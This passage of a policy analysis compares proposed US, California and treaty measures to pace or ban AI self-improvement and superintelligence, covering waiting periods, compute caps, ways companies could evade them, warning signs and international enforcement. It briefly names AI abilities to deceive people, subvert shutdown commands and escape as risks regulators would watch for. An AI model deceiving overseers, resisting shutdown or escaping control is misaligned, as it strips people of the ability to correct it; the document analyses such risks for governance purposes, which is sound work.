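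Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days. The table shows how many model generations a company could complete in a year if it had to wait this way before using each model to help build its successor.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
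|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The longer waits matter most when AI is improving fastest and people would have the least time to react. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table because older models could keep working during the wait. Lifland and colleagues think the two rules work well together because they expect the cap to slow research straight away and the wait to matter more once AI has fully automated research.

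SB 27's waiting period would begin when the developer last changed the model's weights. A company that retrained D to fix a safety fault would have to restart the wait, which gives it a reason to leave small faults unfixed. The state could exempt a repair after evaluators confirmed that it added no research ability.

Both limits would apply without an official having to make a finding first. Only California's Attorney General could enforce them, by suing the company and proving a violation in court, and the company could appeal in the usual way. The maximum fine for each violation would be the greater of $1 million a day and a percentage of worldwide revenue, which the bill also leaves blank. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety work.

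The first limits are supposed to begin on 1 April 2027. An ordinary California bill passed that year would take effect only in January 2028, so meeting that date would require an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The AI Futures Project worries that even April may be too late, because one member's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027.

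The SAFE AI Act's pacing clause is more flexible. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and keep limits on how quickly capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier model development. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill needs to let CAISI reject limits that companies set too high. The clause would probably take effect too late for D, because most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment.

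Anthropic's October draft had no pacing rules. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company's head of federal affairs said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language. The next month, Amodei included speed limits on recursive self-improvement in his outline for legislation.

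### Evasion, measurement and foreign competition

A company can evade a pacing rule by moving the work somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Besides using smaller models, it could rely on outsiders. Under SB 27, a start-up could immediately use the newest model from B's developer for AI research, and the start-up's computing would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then get the results through a purchase, a partnership or new hires. The law could count research that a large developer pays for or has a right to use, but it would be hard to stop a company from learning from a start-up's published paper.

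Measuring compliance is also difficult. The same chip can be used to serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and the same training run may improve both safety and capability. Independent verification of companies' reports on their computing would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after SB 27's cap takes effect. The regulator would have no power to audit before then, so a company could break the cap during those 18 months with little chance of getting caught.

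In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a way around part of the problem. A company could be required to devote 70 percent of its computing to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research, with few exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide which experiments count as safety research, because a company would have little reason to pass off other work as safety research if it had to publish discoveries that helped its competitors. The limit would be severe, since D's developer would need almost eight years for D's training run with the remaining 5 percent of its chips.

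Another proposal is to limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. That number is only an illustration, and a legislature should choose a much lower one. At 1 percent a month, the risk over a year would be about 11 percent from one company and about 30 percent from three.

The government could start by collecting better measurements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would not slow AI development, but its measurements would provide a baseline for a later rule that limits the pace.

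Foreign competition is probably the most serious objection. Amodei supports pacing but thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to steal or copy by training on their outputs.

The strength of that reply depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. If Chinese developers are six months behind and a rule halves the speed of American progress, they would catch up in a year if they continued at full speed, or in two years if they slowed by a quarter. The reply may therefore justify a temporary slowdown, during which governments could negotiate, but it doesn't show that one country could safely keep a strict limit indefinitely.

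### The ban and the pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines by comparison with people or by a system's ability to disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had clear rules. Sanders and Casar say the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

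After the pause, companies would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. Developers would have to satisfy the department, which would make the decision. Criminal penalties would require prosecutors to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted person could appeal.

The pause has no fixed length. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013. A new AI department working at the same speed would need about two and a half years. A President who disliked AI could prolong the pause by never appointing a secretary, and one who disliked regulation could end it with a few pages of weak rules. Congress could reduce both problems by listing which rules the department must issue and requiring its own vote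 after a set time.

People could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The statute would have to specify what happens to a dissolved company's chips and model weights, and to its other products, which hospitals may be using. The regulator should take custody of the weights before a liquidator can sell them.

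Such heavy penalties may also discourage honest reporting. If a test suggested that D was superintelligent, its developer could face dissolution for reporting the result. A safe harbour for companies that stop work and report within, for example, 24 hours would give them more reason to run such tests.

### Enforcing a ban through early signs

Stopping a superintelligence may be impossible once it exists, so a regulator would have to act on earlier signs. The sponsors' list of "precursor characteristics" includes the ability to deceive people. Existing models already have this ability, so its presence can't show how close a company is to building the forbidden system.

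Nuclear inspectors, who have a similar task, track materials so that they don't have to wait until they find a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one. Computation is the nearest equivalent for AI, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to build a superintelligence, and better training methods keep reducing the amount.

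No single sign is good enough, so the response should depend on how much the sign reveals.

| Sign | When it appears | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large purchases of chips or electricity | Months before training | Ask what they are for |
| A planned training run far above earlier ones | Before training | Review the plan and security |
| A sharp rise in dangerous abilities in a saved copy | During training | Stop the run until evaluators have examined the copy |
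| AI doing most of a company's research without people | During internal use | Halt that use until the company meets a higher standard |

Suppose a regulator monitors 300 large models, one of which is on course to become superintelligent. A warning sign that appears in 5 percent of the harmless models would produce about 15 false alarms. That would be tolerable if each alarm led to a week of inspection, but not if it led to a prosecution. Criminal penalties fit better at the end of the process, for people who hide a training run or defy a written order to stop.

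The last sign in the table is the most useful for D and the hardest to see from outside the company. The regulator would need inside evaluators or whistleblowers to learn about it.

### Bringing in other countries

An American ban would not bind a developer in another country. Roll Call reports that Casar has met resistance, including from the industry, to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements official US policy, along with export controls and coordination among allies. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

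In November 2025, MIRI published a fairly complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The draft would also restrict research that could help build superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify.

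The limit of 16 chips restricts how fast a hidden cluster could train a model. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if somebody managed to link a hundred such clusters without losing speed, they could get there in 18 days. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory as well as visit large data centres.

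The treaty would also need a response to countries that refuse to join. The draft lets members take protective action against a country that tries to build superintelligence, which could lead to a serious international conflict over ambiguous evidence. Export controls would be a safer first response, because only a small number of countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. These controls would work less well against a country that already had large stocks of chips or its own factories.

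Current diplomacy is far from this. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help both governments respond to an escaped system, but it wouldn't let either check what the other was training.

### Which powers would reach C and D in time

| Power | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | No: too little training computation | Yes, immediately, if the Secretary learns of the risk |
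| MONITOR Act, approval before release | Only if it counts as advanced | No, because it is never released |
| SB 27, cap and waiting period | No: too little computation and spending | Yes, once the law is in force |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency order | Only if the Act covers it | Yes, soon after enactment |
| SAFE AI Act, pacing | Only if the Act covers it | Yes, but probably not before 2029 |
| Ban Act, pause | No: below 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, if the pause starts before D's training ends |
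| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes: training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal | Yes |

The emergency orders are the fastest option for D, but they depend on somebody telling the Secretary about the risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the company's licensed verifier to do so within 72 hours of identifying an imminent catastrophic risk. A pause could take effect earlier, before training, but if it began after D was finished, the company might still be able to run D unless D counted as superintelligence.

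Most of these powers don't cover C because of thresholds meant to spare small companies paperwork. An emergency power creates no paperwork until an official uses it, so it doesn't need the same threshold. Congress could let the Secretary issue an order against any foundation model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its training computation. This power would cover C without burdening other start-ups, but the Secretary would have to issue the order before C's developer published the weights.
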